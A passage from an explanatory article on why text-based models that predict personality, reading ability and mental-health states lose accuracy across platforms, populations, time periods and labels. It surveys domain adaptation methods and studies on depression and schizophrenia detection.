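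A shift of this size matters when someone applies a cut-off. About 90% of the developers scored below 2.5 for neuroticism on LinkedIn, but only about 40% did on X. A rule that flagged everyone at 2.5 or above would therefore flag about 10% of them based on their LinkedIn posts and about 60% based on their tweets.

Treves and colleagues also emphasise that 78% of the developers differed by at least one point on at least one trait, but this is weaker evidence. When they tested Gemini on 250 Facebook users with known questionnaire scores, its typical error was between 0.9 and 1.3 points, depending on the trait. With errors that large and five traits, many people would differ by a point on some trait even if they wrote the same way on both sites. The LinkedIn samples were also much smaller, with about 10 posts per person compared with 120 tweets. The average shift in neuroticism is more convincing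 because random errors largely cancel out over 100 people.

The shifts varied from person to person, so subtracting a constant would not fix them. One developer wrote long job advertisements on LinkedIn and short posts about the stock market and political causes on X. Gemini rated this person's openness 4.0 on LinkedIn and 1.8 on X, and their conscientiousness 4.1 on LinkedIn and 1.6 on X. The developers had not filled in a personality questionnaire, so it is impossible to tell which account gives the better estimate, or whether either is close.

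## How can a model be adjusted to a platform it was not trained on?

A model that counts words can make errors on a new platform because a word is more or less common there or has a different meaning. Rieman, Jaidka and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation from User-level Facebook Models to County-level Twitter Predictions*, found both problems when they applied personality models trained on Facebook posts to tweets from US counties.

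The word "rt", which marks a retweet, is one of the most frequent words on Twitter but is rare on Facebook. A linear model multiplies each word's weight by its frequency and adds the results to get a score. If the model is trained on Facebook, its weight for "rt" will be unreliable, but this does little harm on Facebook because the word is rare there. If "rt" made up 0.01% of words on Facebook and 2% on Twitter, any error in its weight would affect scores 200 times as much on Twitter.

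People who use the word "jazz" may well score higher on openness, but in Salt Lake City many of them mean the Utah Jazz, a basketball team. A model trained on Facebook posts would therefore overestimate the city's openness.

The available methods for domain adaptation depend on what data the researcher has:

| Available data | Method | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled people on both platforms | EasyAdapt | The weights |
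| Labelled people on the source, unlabelled text from the target | Transfer Component Analysis (TCA), correlation alignment (CORAL) | The features used for training |
| A finished model, unlabelled text from the target | Two-step method of Rieman and colleagues | The word frequencies fed into the model |

### Labelled people on both platforms

EasyAdapt comes from Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*. Let x be the list of numbers that describes a person's writing, such as the share of words in each LIWC category. EasyAdapt makes the list three times as long, with 0 standing for a block of zeros the same length as x:

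Facebook (source): (x, x, 0)

Twitter (target): (x, 0, x)

An ordinary regression on these longer feature lists learns three weights for each feature: g, which applies on both platforms; s, which applies only on Facebook; and t, which applies only on Twitter. The feature's total weight is g + s on Facebook and g + t on Twitter.

Daumé gives the example of adapting a part-of-speech tagger from the Wall Street Journal to reviews of computer hardware. "The" is a determiner in both, so the shared weight is enough. "Monitor" is more likely to be a verb in the newspaper and a noun in the reviews, so it needs a separate weight for each.

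The method works because the regression penalises large weights, which favours weights shared by the two platforms. Suppose a word needs a weight of 1 to fit the Facebook data, and nobody in the Twitter panel used it. The penalty adds up the squared weights, so it is smallest when g and s are both 0.5 and t is 0. The word then has a weight of 0.5 on Twitter, half its Facebook weight. If labelled Twitter users had used the word, their data could raise or lower that weight. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) also describes the method as two models that must be fitted together because they share some of their weights.

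EasyAdapt helps when the target panel is large enough that a model trained on it alone beats the source model. In one of Daumé's tests, a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal mistagged 12.0% of words in biomedical abstracts. One trained on a small set of labelled abstracts mistagged 4.2%, and EasyAdapt mistagged 3.6%. In eight other tests, the source data alone did better than the small target sample, and EasyAdapt never came first. In one of them, it raised the error from 3.6% to 4.9%. Daumé suggests that the source and target were too similar in these cases for the extra weights to be useful.

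This condition often fails for personal attributes because target panels are small. The Facebook models usually beat the models trained on text messages, and with LIWC categories the Facebook stress model did as well on tweets as one trained on tweets. So EasyAdapt changed little when Guntuku and colleagues tried it. The correlation with stress on tweets stayed at 0.23 with LIWC categories and rose from 0.15 to 0.16 with topics. The Facebook posts and tweets also came from the same 601 people, so the tweets added text but no new stress scores.

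Two simpler methods that Daumé also tested need only the trained source model and a few labelled users from the target platform. One adds the source model's prediction as a feature in a new model. The other trains a new model with a penalty for moving away from the source model's weights, and it came second to EasyAdapt in most of the tests.

Labels can also correct a model's confidence. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* tested temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The study chose the number using 625 labelled Reddit comments or 286 labelled tweets. Scaling reduced the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy by 88%, but changed the AUC by less than 0.01, because dividing all scores by the same number hardly affects their order. Training the models further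 on the same few hundred examples raised the AUC by 0.216 on average.

### Unlabelled text from the new platform

Smirnov had tweets from 2,836 users but no PISA scores for them. A researcher without scores for the new platform can still compare its text with the training text and change the features so that they match across the two.

TCA, which Pan, Tsang and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis*, finds a few combinations of features that bring the source and target averages close together while keeping the differences between people as large as possible. Keeping those differences is necessary because a feature that is nearly constant on both platforms matches almost perfectly but contains almost no information about anyone. The researcher then trains a regression on the labelled source users, described by these combinations, and applies it to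 target users described in the same way.

In the stress study, TCA raised the correlation on tweets from 0.23 to 0.27 with LIWC categories and from 0.15 to 0.18 with topics. Each gain is about the size of the sampling error for 601 people. With LIWC categories, the correlation after TCA was also higher than that of the model trained on tweets (0.22). Unless the gain is due to chance, TCA must have had some effect other than removing the mismatch between platforms.

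Compression may have helped, because replacing many features with a few combinations reduces overfitting even when the two platforms are identical. Pan and colleagues' results on six text-classification tasks support this. Accuracy averaged 77.5% without adaptation, 84.0% with ten TCA components, and 80.9% with ten components from a method that compresses the data without trying to match the two sources. That method achieved about half of TCA's gain.

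Guntuku and colleagues then used the adapted model with LIWC categories to estimate stress in US counties from tweets. The estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with Gallup telephone surveys, compared with 0.26 for the best model trained on a single platform and 0.24 for a prediction from age, gender, income and education. Adaptation therefore raised the share of variation explained from about 7% to 12%, an improvement the researchers report as statistically significant.

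CORAL, introduced in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015), matches how features vary together on the source and target platforms. It first puts every feature on a common scale, separately for each platform. This step alone would help with the family words in the earlier example, where the gap between relaxed and stressed users was ten times smaller on Twitter than on Facebook. If the overall spread of family words is also ten times smaller on Twitter, dividing by each platform's spread makes the two gaps equal.

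The features may still be correlated differently on the two platforms. If people on Facebook who write about family nearly always write about church too, a regression trained there can divide the weight between the two topics in almost any way and predict equally well. But if some Twitter users write only about family and others only about church, the division affects the predictions.

CORAL removes the correlations from the source data and replaces them with those of the target:

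X′ = X · C_S^(−1/2) · C_T^(1/2)

X is the table of source features, and C_S and C_T are the source and target covariance matrices, which record how each pair of features varies together. The researcher trains the model on X′ with the original labels. For a linear model, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) applies the transformation to the weights instead. That version could work without the source posts, since a covariance matrix contains no individual's text.

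CORAL improved accuracy only slightly on text. Sun and colleagues trained models to recognise positive reviews of one type of Amazon product and tested them on another type. Average accuracy was 76.7% without adaptation and 78.0% with CORAL, but only 63.0% with TCA, even though TCA had helped to detect stress. CORAL's gains were larger for images, and Sun and colleagues suggest that word counts, which are mostly zeros, are too weakly correlated to benefit much. Averaged word embeddings don't have these zeros and might benefit more, but Sun and colleagues left deep text features for later work.

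Both methods assume that the same features go with the same trait on both platforms once the data have been transformed. Pan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Checking it requires labels from the target platform, and a researcher who had them could use EasyAdapt.

### Only the finished model

The posts and questionnaire answers behind a personality model are private and almost impossible to anonymise, so research teams often share only the model. Rieman and colleagues designed a method that adjusts the word frequencies in the target data without changing the model. They used it to apply models trained on 65,896 Facebook users to tweets from 2,197 to 2,651 US counties in each year from 2012 to 2014.

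The first step deals with words like "jazz". For every word, it replaces the frequencies in the 5% of counties that use the word most with the average over all counties. It then rescales each county's frequencies so that they add up to one. The affected words differ by county. They include "eagles" in Philadelphia and "jazz" in Salt Lake City, where the change lowers estimated openness. In Venango County, Pennsylvania, they include words from an Indonesian song, which had pushed estimated openness to an extreme low.

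This step can also remove real information. For San Francisco, it removed "art", "vintage" and "technology", which lowered the city's openness estimate. People there may use these words often because many of them are open to new experiences.

The second step deals with words like "rt". For each word, let F be its average frequency among Facebook users and T its average frequency in the Twitter counties. If

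|F − T| / (F + T) > 0.8

the method replaces the word's frequency in every county with F. The word then adds the same amount to every county's score and no longer affects the ranking. For a word that is more common on Twitter, the condition becomes T − F > 0.8T + 0.8F, or 0.2T > 1.8F, which means T > 9F. The rule therefore neutralises words that are more than nine times as common on one platform as on the other. A threshold of 0.9, which Rieman and colleagues also tried, would require a nineteenfold difference, and it gave slightly worse results.

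Besides "rt", the rule removes "tweets", "followers", "farmville" (a Facebook game) and the names of years. It would also remove a word that behaved like the family words above, which are ten times as common on Facebook but distinguish relaxed from stressed users on both platforms. Rescaling would keep that information.

Rieman and colleagues averaged the county estimates by state and compared them with a large personality survey. These are the correlations:

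| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| CORAL | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| TCA | 0.70 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Two-step method | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Only the two-step method improved on the unadapted model for every trait, although its gains for agreeableness and conscientiousness were tiny. TCA did much better on those two traits and equally well on openness, but its extraversion estimates were worthless. Without extraversion, TCA would have the highest average. CORAL did worse than the unadapted model on every trait except conscientiousness. Rieman and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme values, which can distort a method that minimises squared differences.

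These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only about 50 states. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.45 is about 0.20 to 0.65, so we can't tell from the table which method is best for a given trait.

The study's other checks are weaker evidence. Before adaptation, some counties' scores were more than ten standard deviations from the average. Adaptation reduced kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is 3 for a bell curve, from between 8 and 36 to between 2 and 4. But replacing the highest frequencies of every word with averages will almost inevitably produce fewer extreme scores, whether or not the scores are accurate. The correlation between estimated openness and education also rose from 0.32 to 0.55, as psychologists would expect, but a method could produce expected correlations for the wrong reasons.

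Most of the improvement came from the first step, which corrects for differences between counties. The second step, which corrects for the move from Facebook to Twitter, gave inconsistent results alone and helped mainly when combined with the first.

In *Regional personality assessment through social media language* (2021), Giorgi, Nguyen and colleagues applied the same method to about 6 million Twitter users in 2,041 counties. Their estimates correlated with county survey averages at 0.61 for openness and 0.40 for emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), but only 0.12 for extraversion, 0.06 for conscientiousness and −0.16 for agreeableness. The correlation for agreeableness became positive when they required more Twitter users and survey answers per county.

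They also compared their state estimates with three surveys, and the correlations for agreeableness were 0.58, 0.13 and −0.05. The 0.58 came from the survey that Rieman and colleagues had used, so TCA's lead on agreeableness might not hold up against another survey.

The low correlations may be partly due to the surveys. People may judge their conscientiousness by comparing themselves with their neighbours, so a county of very diligent people could get an ordinary average score. Several studies have found that regions with higher self-reported conscientiousness have lower incomes and higher mortality, the reverse of the pattern among individuals. In Giorgi and colleagues' data, counties with higher estimated conscientiousness had lower mortality.

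### What word embeddings fix and what they miss

Embeddings already help with this, because they let Smirnov's model score words that nobody in the panel used, but differences in word frequency between platforms remain a problem. Suppose the model gives "rt" a score of 520, perhaps because its vector is close to those of English words, which tend to score high, while an average word scores 480. Adding "rt" to a tweet of nine average words would raise the tweet's score by 4 points. The raw scores of students with 20 posts probably have a standard deviation of only about 10 points, so someone who mostly retweets could move well up the ranking. A researcher could adapt the ninefold rule by leaving out every word that is more than nine times as common in tweets as in VK posts, or the reverse. This would need only word counts from each platform.

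Embeddings can't correct for a change in a word's social meaning if its vector stays the same. On VK, users who mention Nabokov tend to have high reading scores. If a line from one of his novels became a popular joke on Twitter, weak readers might quote it as often as strong ones. "Nabokov" would still be close to "Bradbury" and "Camus", so the model would give it a high score. Contextual encoders can distinguish the basketball team from the music because the surrounding words differ, but strong and weak readers might use the same words around Nabokov's name. TCA and CORAL can't detect the change either, and the ninefold rule would catch it only if the joke made the name far more common.

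Newer work often adapts the encoder by training it further on unlabelled text from the relevant field. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) continued RoBERTa's training on Reddit posts from forums about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, then used the model to detect stress. It reached an F1 of 82% on tweets and 81% on a Reddit collection. The paper takes the similar scores as evidence that the model learned patterns not specific to one platform. But one collection may be easier than the other, so similar scores don't rule out a loss in performance on one of them.

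Other projects try to make up for scarce labels. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) uses domain adaptation to predict the Big Five on Reddit from the more plentiful labels of another personality test, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI). *PAT* (2026), a system for detecting depression in social media users, uses personality information to create additional training data. Neither approach would detect a change in a word's social meaning on a new platform, because that requires users there whose attribute is known.

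## What happens when the people, the period or the label changes too?

Same-user comparisons keep the people and their traits fixed, but most uses of these models don't. A researcher trains a model on one group, applies it to different people whose posts may come from other years, and checks its predictions against a different measure of the trait. Novikov and colleagues concluded that text-based personality models perform substantially worse outside the setting that produced their training data, though still better than guessing.

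If a model transfers poorly because the vocabulary has changed, unlabelled text from the new platform may be enough to fix it, but if the label is bad, researchers have to measure the trait again. Most of the evidence comes from mental health research, because several teams in that field have tested already trained models on new people.

### New people on the same platform

On the Facebook posts of 120 other Americans, the correlation between the Facebook model's predictions of age and true age fell from 0.86 to 0.68. The platform and the attribute were the same, so the drop must come from the people, or perhaps from when they wrote.

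Some of a drop like this can be harmless. A correlation depends on how much people differ from each other, and the new group may simply be more alike than the old one. Let r be the correlation in the original group, and let u be the new group's spread of true values (its standard deviation) divided by the original group's. If the predictions are equally noisy around the true values in both groups, the new correlation is

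r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If ages in the new group had 55% of the original spread, that alone would account for the age model's fall from 0.86 to 0.68. A narrower spread would also weaken predictions of reading scores. Smirnov's model has a correlation of 0.42 in a national panel. At a selective university where reading scores have a standard deviation of 60 points instead of 100, the correlation would drop to 0.27, even if every word were related to reading scores exactly as it was on VK.

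### From 0.32 to 0.12

Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019), in *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*, used a model trained on the status updates of 28,749 Facebook users who had filled in a personality questionnaire. The model's predictions correlated at 0.32 with the part of the questionnaire's neuroticism scale that measures a tendency towards depression. When the researchers applied the model to the tweets of 887 Americans who had taken a survey, its predictions correlated with depression at 0.12, so the share of variation explained fell from about 10% to 1.4%.

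They attribute the drop to differences in vocabulary and topics between Facebook and Twitter. But the label had changed too. The Twitter users filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, which measures recent symptoms, whereas a personality questionnaire measures what someone is usually like.

A rough calculation suggests that the new questionnaire probably can't explain the whole drop. If the predictions are related to the second questionnaire only through what it shares with the first, the new correlation is the old one multiplied by the correlation between the two questionnaires. Questionnaires for the same personality trait usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9, so 0.32 would fall to between 0.19 and 0.29. Allowing for sampling error in a group of 887, the true Twitter correlation is between about 0.05 and 0.18, which is below that range.

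The change of platform could explain most of the remaining drop. In the same-user stress study, the topic model kept about half of its correlation on tweets, and the model based on LIWC categories kept about four fifths. Multiplying 0.32 by a half for the platform and by three quarters for the questionnaire gives 0.12, which leaves no drop for the change of people to explain. Using four fifths instead of a half gives 0.19, and the change of people would then account for a further drop of a little over a third. The fall from 0.32 to 0.12 is therefore weak evidence that the model fails on different people, but good evidence that a model's accuracy on its own panel is a poor predictor of its accuracy after several changes at once.

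The anxiety results fit this reading. The Twitter survey measured anxiety with the same type of scale as the Facebook study, and the correlation was 0.20. The researchers do not give a separate Facebook figure for anxiety, so the size of the drop in correlation is unknown.

In the same study, Guntuku and colleagues also used the Facebook model's predicted depression scores as labels for 4,132 other Twitter users, none of whom had taken the depression survey. They trained a second model to predict these labels from the pictures the users had posted, and its predictions correlated with the labels at up to 0.62. Among the surveyed users, the best correlation between a picture-based prediction and the questionnaire score was only 0.17.

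The 0.62 measures how well one model agrees with another. Both may be picking up age and gender, which are visible in pictures as well as in words. The assigned scores were still useful for training, since a picture model trained on them did about as well on the surveyed users (0.164) as one trained on real survey answers (0.167). But a reader who saw only the 0.62 would greatly overestimate how much pictures reveal about depression.

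### People missing from the panel

A model can also work well on average but badly for some of the people it covers. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, examined two widely used Twitter collections, of 950 and 2,800 users. In each, half the users had declared a depression diagnosis in a tweet, and the other half were controls.

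The researchers estimated the make-up of a representative collection by combining survey estimates of depression in the United States with the demographics of American Twitter users. White users were over-represented in both collections. Hispanic users were the most under-represented group, and the training part of the smaller collection contained no Hispanic men. Women were also over-represented, even after accounting for their being almost twice as likely as men to have depression.

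Aguirre and colleagues then trained depression models on these collections. The inputs included averaged word vectors, as in Smirnov's model, along with word counts, LIWC categories and topics. The models did worse for under-represented groups, and the researchers could not fully explain the gap by the groups' small numbers in the data. They had to combine all non-White users into one category because each group was so small, which makes the size of the gap uncertain.

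Nobody had recorded the users' race or gender, so Aguirre and colleagues inferred both from the tweets with other models, which were right 82% and 83% of the time in their own tests. If the errors are random, they mix the groups and make the measured gap smaller than the real one. To limit this, the researchers kept only users whose group the model predicted with more than 95% confidence. Two other methods, one based on users' names, led to similar results.

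The label may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. People can declare a diagnosis only if a doctor has given them one, and Aguirre and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to receive treatment for depression. A Black user with untreated depression is more likely to end up among the controls, and the model then learns to treat that user's way of writing as a sign of good health.

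These errors can change conclusions about whole populations. One earlier study that Aguirre and colleagues discuss applied depression models to social media and estimated higher rates among Black and Hispanic people than among White people. In contrast, one large US survey found no difference between the groups, and another found depression to be 1.25 times as common among White people. The surveys may also have errors, so this doesn't prove the models wrong, but a model trained on a skewed panel can't settle the disagreement.

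### Declared diagnoses and real patients

Researchers often use declared diagnoses as labels because they can collect thousands of them without recruiting patients. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether models trained on such labels can recognise people clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia.

They built three models from Twitter users. The first treated everyone who followed a schizophrenia support organisation's account as having the illness, a shortcut that an earlier study had used with a similar account. The second used people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis. The third used only those whose announcements seemed genuine after two psychiatrists had read them and the surrounding tweets. For all three, the comparison group was other Twitter users with similar numbers of posts and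 followers. A fourth model used 68 patients and 46 healthy volunteers who had shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. The researchers tested all four on another 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers.

| People labelled as having schizophrenia | Users in training, with controls | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organisation | 1,400 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
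| People who declared a diagnosis | 757 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Declared diagnoses that psychiatrists found genuine | 260 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosed patients | 114 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model with the best cross-validated result did worst on real patients. Its AUC was 0.20, which means that when a patient was paired with a healthy volunteer, it gave the volunteer the higher score for schizophrenia 80% of the time. It detected 10% of the patients and flagged 56% of the volunteers.

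Its word weights show why, since "mental health", "illness", "help", "thanks" and "stigma" all raised a user's score. Followers of a support organisation include caregivers, professionals and campaigners, who use these words a lot. Swear words lowered the score, and one of the patients the model missed swore constantly. The model built on psychiatrists' judgements missed another patient because they posted mostly about travel and hobbies and wrote nothing about symptoms or personal struggles.

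With only 29 people in the test, the figures are rough. The first model, with an AUC of 0.20, was almost certainly worse than guessing (95% range about 0.01 to 0.39), and the patient model was almost certainly better (about 0.67 to 0.97). The ranges for the two models in between include 0.5, so the study can't show that either is better than guessing, or that the psychiatrists' checks helped.

The platform changed along with the label. The first three models learned from tweets, but 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook. The archives were also much larger, averaging 111,613 posts per patient compared with 1,647 per follower of the support organisation. The volunteers, whom the researchers had screened for psychiatric disorders, may also write differently from randomly chosen Twitter users.

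Ernala and colleagues checked whether the platforms were comparable by measuring the similarity between the average word vectors of the Facebook and Twitter text. On a scale where 1 is identical, the similarity was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. These scores are weak evidence that the platforms are comparable, because a similar measure gave 0.91 between the patients and the followers of the support organisation, and the model trained on those followers still did worse than guessing. Averages over so much text are similar almost regardless of who wrote it. The study shows that a good cross-validated result on declared diagnoses does not guarantee a usable clinical model, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure came from the labels and how much from the platform.

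### When the ranking survives but the scores do not

A new label or a new group of people can also shift everyone's scores, as the move from LinkedIn to X did for neuroticism. R² reveals such a shift if researchers calculate it directly from the errors on the new data instead of squaring the correlation. It is then 1 minus the total squared error, divided by the total squared error of guessing the new group's average for everybody. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the predictions have a standard deviation of s, correlate with the true values at r, and are too high by d on average. Then

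R² = 2rs − s² − d²

For well-scaled predictions, s equals r and d is 0, so R² is r². Smirnov's r of 0.42 gives an R² of 0.18. If the predictions for a new group were all too high, or all too low, by 0.42 standard deviations (42 PISA points), R² would be zero. With a larger shift it would be negative, so guessing the group's average would give smaller errors than the model.

When a model has a negative R² on a new population, measuring a small number of people from that population can be enough to estimate the shift and correct for it. This correction doesn't help if the correlation between predicted and measured values is near zero.

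### Labels that go out of date

Depression comes and goes, but most data collections give each person one label for all their posts. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, returned to the smaller of the two Twitter collections above. Its users had posted their diagnoses more than five years earlier, and the researchers collected what they had tweeted since. They split the tweets into three periods of three years, trained a model on each, and tested each model on all three, always on users it had not seen. Every user contributed 250 randomly chosen tweets per period, so differences in the amount of text can't explain the results. These are the AUCs:

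| Period of the training tweets | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Older tweets seem to have remained useful for training. On tweets from 2018 to 2021, the model trained on the oldest tweets did as well as one trained on tweets from the same years. The highest AUC came from training on tweets from the period in which users declared their diagnoses, not on the newest tweets.

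The labels became outdated much faster. One researcher read up to 30 tweets per person, selecting those that had most raised the model's estimate of depression, and looked for signs that match the clinical criteria. Among people with a declared diagnosis, 76% showed at least some evidence of depression in the first period, 45% in the second and 39% in the third. Two other readers agreed only moderately with these judgements. About 4% of the control group also showed strong evidence of depression in the first period.

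If users without signs of depression looked just like controls, so that the model could only guess about them, its AUC would have fallen from 0.71 when 76% of the group showed signs to about 0.61 when only 39% did. In the last period it was actually 0.68. Harrigian and Dredze also found the loss of accuracy too small for such a large drop in evidence. Thirty tweets may be too few to find the signs, or the model may partly recognise something that doesn't fade when the depression does.

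Word meanings can change too, even if the people and the platform stay the same. "Isolated" usually suggested loneliness before 2020, but during the pandemic it could mean that somebody had caught the virus. If a depression model gives the word a high weight, its estimate of depression will rise even if nobody's mood has changed. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) examines this risk for estimates of mental health during COVID-19. A shift that affects everyone equally doesn't change how people rank, so it does the most damage to studies that track a population's average over time. Harrigian and Dredze note that such studies have produced inconsistent results, some of which conflict with traditional measurements.

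Smirnov's model has a version of the ageing problem, because it pairs 2012 reading scores with posts that students mostly wrote later. Reading skill is surely more stable than depression, but students who were fifteen in 2012 went on to very different lives. Suppose their reading in 2012 correlated at 0.8 with their reading when they wrote the posts. The published correlation of 0.42 would then be compatible with two possibilities. If the posts reflect reading at the time of writing, the model's correlation with reading at that time would be 0.42 / 0.8, or about 0.53. If the posts instead reflect what was settled by age fifteen, such as family background, it would be 0.42 × 0.8, or about 0.34.

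### What the model has learned instead of the trait

A model can be accurate on its own panel because it relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the trait there, a problem called confounding. When Harrigian and Dredze looked at which tweets drove the depression model's predictions, they found a surplus of fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato among users with a declared diagnosis. The control group had an unusual number of daily horoscope tweets. The fan accounts make some sense, since people were discussing young celebrities' mental health, but they would be unlikely to help identify depressed people ten years later.

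People with a declared diagnosis also tended to write openly about sex, family conflict and drugs. Harrigian and Dredze suspect that people who are comfortable announcing a diagnosis in public are also comfortable sharing other private matters. If so, the model may detect people who overshare and miss depressed people who keep their problems to themselves. This would also explain why it stayed accurate when most of the visible signs of depression had gone, because a habit of oversharing can outlast an episode of depression.

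Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, had already found substantial losses when they moved depression models from one platform to another. They also identified several unreliable confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate a model's accuracy. Their published code lists two Twitter and three Reddit collections that the project used or planned to use. One of the Reddit collections has restricted topics, which makes it harder for a model to succeed simply by recognising conversations about depression.

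One remedy is to limit the evidence a model can use. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* (2022) tied models to the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and found that they transferred better to other collections. A model that has to find evidence of symptoms such as poor sleep or hopelessness can't rely on unrelated cues such as mentions of Harry Styles.

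### Cars, the army and reading scores

The low-scoring words in Smirnov's model include terms for car parts, traffic accidents, computer games and the army. These words could be signs of weak reading, but they could also be signs that the writer is male. In PISA 2012, girls outscored boys in reading by an average of 38 points across OECD countries, which is almost a year of schooling. Gender is also easy to infer from text, and the Facebook model got it right for 92% of users.

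The gap in reading scores between boys and girls is too small for gender to explain most of the model's accuracy. With equal numbers of boys and girls, each group's average is 19 points from the overall average. If the standard deviation is 100, a model using only gender would have a correlation of 0.19 with reading scores and explain less than 4% of the variation, while Smirnov's model explains 18%. Even if its predictions included all the information that gender provides about reading scores, the correlation among students of the same gender would still be about 0.38. Star signs are also on the low-scoring list, and they are not a typically male topic.

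Gender could still distort comparisons between institutions. Suppose students at two universities read equally well, but one is 80% male and the other 30% male. A model that scored every man 38 points below a woman who reads equally well would put the first university 19 points below the second, about half a year of schooling. Averaging over more users would not reduce this error.

The army words raise a different problem. Russian men can be called up from the age of 18, but full-time students can defer. A man who writes about his military oath at 19 has probably not gone straight to university. Weak reading at fifteen makes that more likely, as does growing up in a family that can't afford to support a student. These words are a good sign of a low score in Smirnov's panel because the posts came later than the test. They would be useless for ranking fifteen-year-olds, who are too young to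 serve, and could mislead in a country without conscription.

Social class is harder to separate from reading ability than gender is, because it affects both how well children learn to read and what they write about. PISA asks students about their parents' education and occupations, so a researcher with access to the panel could test whether the model still distinguishes strong from weak readers among students from similar families.

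### The 2026 audit

The most dramatic recent figures come from *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*. Pall and Yadav trained four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, to sort 35,556 posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress. On other posts from the same collection, the models had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99. On a collection of Reddit comments, the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 for three of the models. The fourth had already been trained on that collection, and the earlier training data of the model that scored 0.69 had included part of it. On tweets, the same three models scored only 0.60 to 0.61.

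Part of the fall may come from the labels, since the Reddit and Twitter collections had only emotion labels, which the researchers converted. Sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became depression, fear and nervousness became anxiety, anger and annoyance became stress, and almost everything else became normal. A complaint about a late bus would therefore be labelled stress, and a model that called it normal would be marked wrong even though most other standards would count that answer as right.

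The researchers also tried broader categories, such as normal versus everything else. This can reduce disagreement over whether a comment shows anxiety or stress, but an emotion in a single comment is still not the same as a mental health condition.

The models used only the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. Because text length differed between the collections, this cut off the end of 59% of the posts in the original test set but hardly affected the other two collections. The mix of categories changed too, with depression making up 57% of the training collection but 30% of the tweets. The training collection already combined posts from several platforms, so the study doesn't compare one platform with another as its title suggests.

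The models were close to useless for sorting posts in the new data. They labelled 41% to 47% of tweets correctly, while labelling every tweet "normal" would have been right 44% of the time. On Reddit they labelled 75% to 79% of comments correctly. The study's figure for a model that always answers "normal" implies that about 81% of the comments were normal, so always giving that answer would have been right more often than any of the four models.

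For each model and category, the researchers also compared the ten most influential words on different platforms, and in 14 of 16 cases the lists had no word in common. This could mean that the models had learned features of the original collection that have little to do with mental health. But such short lists will also differ if one collection consists of long personal accounts and the other of one-line comments.

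Further training on a few hundred labelled comments or tweets raises the average AUC, over all models and both platforms, by 0.216, from about 0.64 to about 0.85. That is a much larger improvement than any unlabelled method achieved for stress or personality. However, the extra examples taught the models both how people write on the new platform and that anger now counts as stress. The study can't separate these two effects because it has no Reddit comments or tweets with the original kind of label.

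The result also concerns single posts, which people can label by reading them, but nobody can tell a writer's PISA score from a tweet. To get a few hundred labelled examples for Smirnov's model on Twitter, a researcher would have to find tweets by students who had taken the test, and a few hundred tweets from ten such students would provide only ten scores.

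## Have large language models replaced trained predictors?

Anyone can paste a person's posts into a large language model and ask for an attribute, without collecting more training data such as students' PISA scores. This works well for facts that a careful reader could work out from the posts, such as the user's city or job. For traits that only a test or questionnaire can establish, prompting has mostly done worse than models trained on a labelled panel. There seems to be no published test of prompting on reading scores.

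### Asking instead of training

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, studied 1,000 Facebook users from the myPersonality project who had completed a 100-question personality questionnaire. According to the 2023 preprint of the same title, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each user's latest 200 status updates in batches of 20 and asked the models to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits. They repeated this three times and averaged the ratings. The models received no examples of other users' scores (a zero-shot setting), and the researchers used the questionnaire scores only to check the ratings.

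A trained model moved from Facebook to Twitter loses accuracy partly because its weights were fitted to Facebook posts. Prompting a large language model avoids this problem, but people may still reveal less on the new platform, and the scores may still shift. Gemini, for example, rated the same developers as far more neurotic on X than on LinkedIn.

Researchers who prompt a model instead of training one still need a panel of people whose attribute is known, because otherwise they can't tell whether the answers are accurate or run too high or too low. For example, *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) asked small open-source models whether each Big Five trait was present in a text. More detailed prompts made the models answer "present" too often, which a researcher without labels would not have noticed.

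### Clues and tendencies

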